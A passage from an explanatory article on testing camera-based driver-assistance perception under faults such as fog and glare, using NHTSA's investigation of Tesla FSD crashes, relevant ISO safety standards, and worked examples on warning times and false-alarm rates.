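The more often a fault occurs, the more testing it needs. Suppose the developer wants to show that each fault in the invented table causes fewer than 0.1 lane departures per million kilometres. For glare, the chance of failure must be below one in 20,000, and showing this would take 60,000 independent episodes without a failure. The colour filter needs no tests, because even if the fault always caused a failure, it would lead to only 0.01 departures per million kilometres. But the developer needs good repair records to know that the fault is so rare.

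### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

A US investigation of Tesla gives a real example of camera faults on the road. In October 2024, after four crash reports, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to supervise it.

By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, including one that killed someone and one that injured someone. FSD relies on cameras alone to detect the road and other traffic. Its degradation detection system should warn the driver when the cameras can no longer see well enough. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, this system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before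 the crash.

Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to the agency. Tesla's own analysis found that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, the true share that the update may have affected could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

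The nine crashes are probably not a complete count either. Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla's responses also revealed other crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). In the document that opened the analysis, NHTSA extended its concern to the degradation detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and listed six more incidents to examine.

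In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Tesla asked for more time on eight of them and got until 23 September, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The requests about warning times and detection distances were still due by 12 August.

The public may never see Tesla's answers to NHTSA. Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of an earlier response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) for data on 22 incidents, Tesla argued that publication would reveal how its software works and how it investigates incidents. Tesla didn't immediately respond to a request for comment when the investigation moved to its current phase, according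 to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

The late October timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) lists no recall from this investigation. As of early December, there were no reports of a recall or of the investigation closing.

### Warning the driver in time

Most campaigns measure how well a perception model performs under a fault. The Tesla crashes suggest also measuring whether the vehicle detects when the model is performing poorly.

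A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stopped lorry in fog would need 135 metres to stop if the driver took 2 seconds to react (60 metres) and the car then slowed by 6 metres per second every second (75 metres). If the cameras could detect the lorry only from 60 metres away, the car would hit it at about 48 km/h even if it braked at that instant. A useful warning therefore has to come from recognising the fog before the lorry is visible.

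Suppose the fog thickens gradually, and the detection distance falls below 135 metres two seconds after the car enters it. The software recognises the fog 5 seconds after entry and alerts the driver at 5.5 seconds. The car has then driven too fast for its detection distance for 3.5 seconds, or 105 metres, without a warning. A campaign can measure this period precisely because the tester knows when the fog began and how it thickened, whereas someone studying a recording of a real crash has to estimate both from the video.

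A test with sudden fog could make the detection system look faster than it is, because fog that appears between one frame and the next is easier to notice than fog that builds up over a minute. Results can be similarly misleading if the system responds to the generator's artefacts. Clean frames redrawn by the generator are a good check for this, since they should cause no alert.

A test also needs many clean clips to measure false alarms, because a system that warned all the time would never miss a fault. Suppose a degradation detector catches 95% of degraded minutes and raises a false alarm in 2% of clear ones. In a campaign with equal numbers of degraded and clear minutes, 98% of its alerts are correct. If only 1% of real driving is degraded, 10,000 minutes contain 100 degraded minutes and 9,900 clear ones. The detector gives 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones. About two-thirds of its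 alerts are therefore false, and drivers may start to ignore them.

NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more real cases to go undetected.

### What the regulator wants to measure

A fault campaign could supply several of the figures in the July request:

| NHTSA's request | How a campaign could measure it | What it would still leave open |
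|---|---|---|
| Time from the first view of an obscured area to its recognition | Count the frames between the start of the fault and the software's internal signal | Whether real fog or dust develops in the same way |
| Time from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement | Run the complete driving software with a simulated camera stream | Whether the driver notices and reacts |
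| Maximum detection and classification distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Bring an object closer under fixed conditions until the software finds and identifies it | Whether synthetic and real conditions give the same distance |
| Correct alerts, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences | Run clips with known faults and clean clips | How common each case is on the road |
| Monthly mileage by driving mode, and the change in crash rate after an update | Not possible | Requires fleet data |

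The agency also asks for measurable conditions, such as visibility range or fog density. Testers who use the distance formula can report that the system detected a car at 90 metres when visibility was 150 metres.

Tests on saved images cover only part of the table. Filling in the second row requires the software that decides when to alert the driver, which outside researchers usually don't have. Measuring the driver's response requires tests with people. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to see any studies of how this affected drivers. An image campaign would miss any such effect because it would give the same alert time before and after the change.

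Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Its contents are not public, but Electrek infers from the title that it shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss. A tester could check whether radar does this by running the same foggy drives with and without it. Possenti and colleagues describe radar as highly resilient to bad weather, but they also note that combining sensors can hide a degraded sensor without identifying it. A car with radar would therefore still need a way to detect a blinded camera.

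### What the standards ask for

Three ISO documents bear on this kind of evidence. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctioning electronics, has its own version of the risk equation for random hardware faults:

$$\lambda_{\text{residual}} = \lambda \, (1 - DC)$$

*DC* is the diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that a safety mechanism catches. If a camera component has 100 dangerous faults per billion hours and the mechanism catches 99% of them, one per billion hours remains. The standard's target for ASIL D, the most demanding safety level, is fewer than ten dangerous hardware failures per billion hours.

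Fault injection can support the 99% figure, and ISO 26262 recommends it more strongly at higher safety levels. The 100 has to come from component reliability data. Coverage also has to reflect how common each fault is. A mechanism that catches nine of ten fault types doesn't have 90% coverage if the tenth type accounts for half of all faults.

The standard also covers confidence in software tools. An image generator that draws fog too thinly could hide a weakness in the driving model, so a developer who uses its images as safety evidence needs to show that such mistakes are unlikely or that other checks would catch them.

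ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Under this standard, developers set criteria for acceptable risk, test known hazardous scenarios, and look for unknown ones. A campaign is well suited to testing the known scenarios and may also reveal new ones. But it can't show how much risk remains in scenarios nobody has identified, which is one reason developers drive long distances on real roads.

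ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), builds on both standards for vehicle functions that use AI, such as a perception model. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component, choose suitable training and test data, and give a reasoned argument that the evidence meets the requirements. That evidence can include results on degraded images if the developer can explain why the images represent the conditions the vehicle will drive in.

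None of the three sets a universal pass mark for generated images. A lane model that keeps its error below 20 centimetres in synthetic fog meets a requirement only if the developer has already explained why 20 centimetres is safe for the vehicle and road involved.

### A safety case with field data

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A campaign can support a specific claim in that argument, for example that the car warns the driver within two seconds when visibility falls below 150 metres. Supporting the claim that fog causes fewer than one crash per 100 million kilometres also requires data on how often fog occurs and what drivers do after a warning.

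Fleet data can measure overall crash rates, but how safe a vehicle looks depends on what it is compared with. Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). That is at least seven times Tesla's estimate of the US average, but only 2.4 to 2.7 times the figure for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. By the rule of three, a test fleet would need to drive about 15 million miles without a major collision to show that a new system averages at least 5 million miles per major collision.

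Such averages can hide a weakness in fog. If fog accounts for 0.5% of the distance and makes a crash ten times as likely, it raises the overall crash rate by only 4.5%. That is less than the 12% spread in Tesla's figures, which range from 5.1 to 5.7 million miles.

The mileage NHTSA requested wouldn't solve this problem, because the agency asked for it by month, vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility. The agency could use it to calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole, but would need the distance driven in fog to calculate the rate in fog.

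Outside researchers have even less information. In its report on a fatal crash in Naples, Florida, in September 2026, Tesla confirmed that Autopilot or FSD was active. The company withheld the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road met the system's operating conditions, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida* (2026). Without this information, a researcher can't match a crash to a fault in a campaign or check whether a later update corrected it.

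A manufacturer has the data to compare its campaign results with its fleet's records from the road. Suppose the car gives an alert in 95% of fog episodes in the campaign, and the manufacturer uses weather records matched to the cars' routes to estimate 200 such episodes per million kilometres. The fleet should then record about 190 fog alerts in that distance. If it records only 80, either fog was rarer on those routes than estimated or the system misses real fog more often than synthetic fog. Reviewers could find out which by checking a random sample of camera clips from the foggy routes, including clips with no alert. This comparison doesn't require any crashes, so a manufacturer with a large fleet could make it long before there were enough collisions to compare crash rates.
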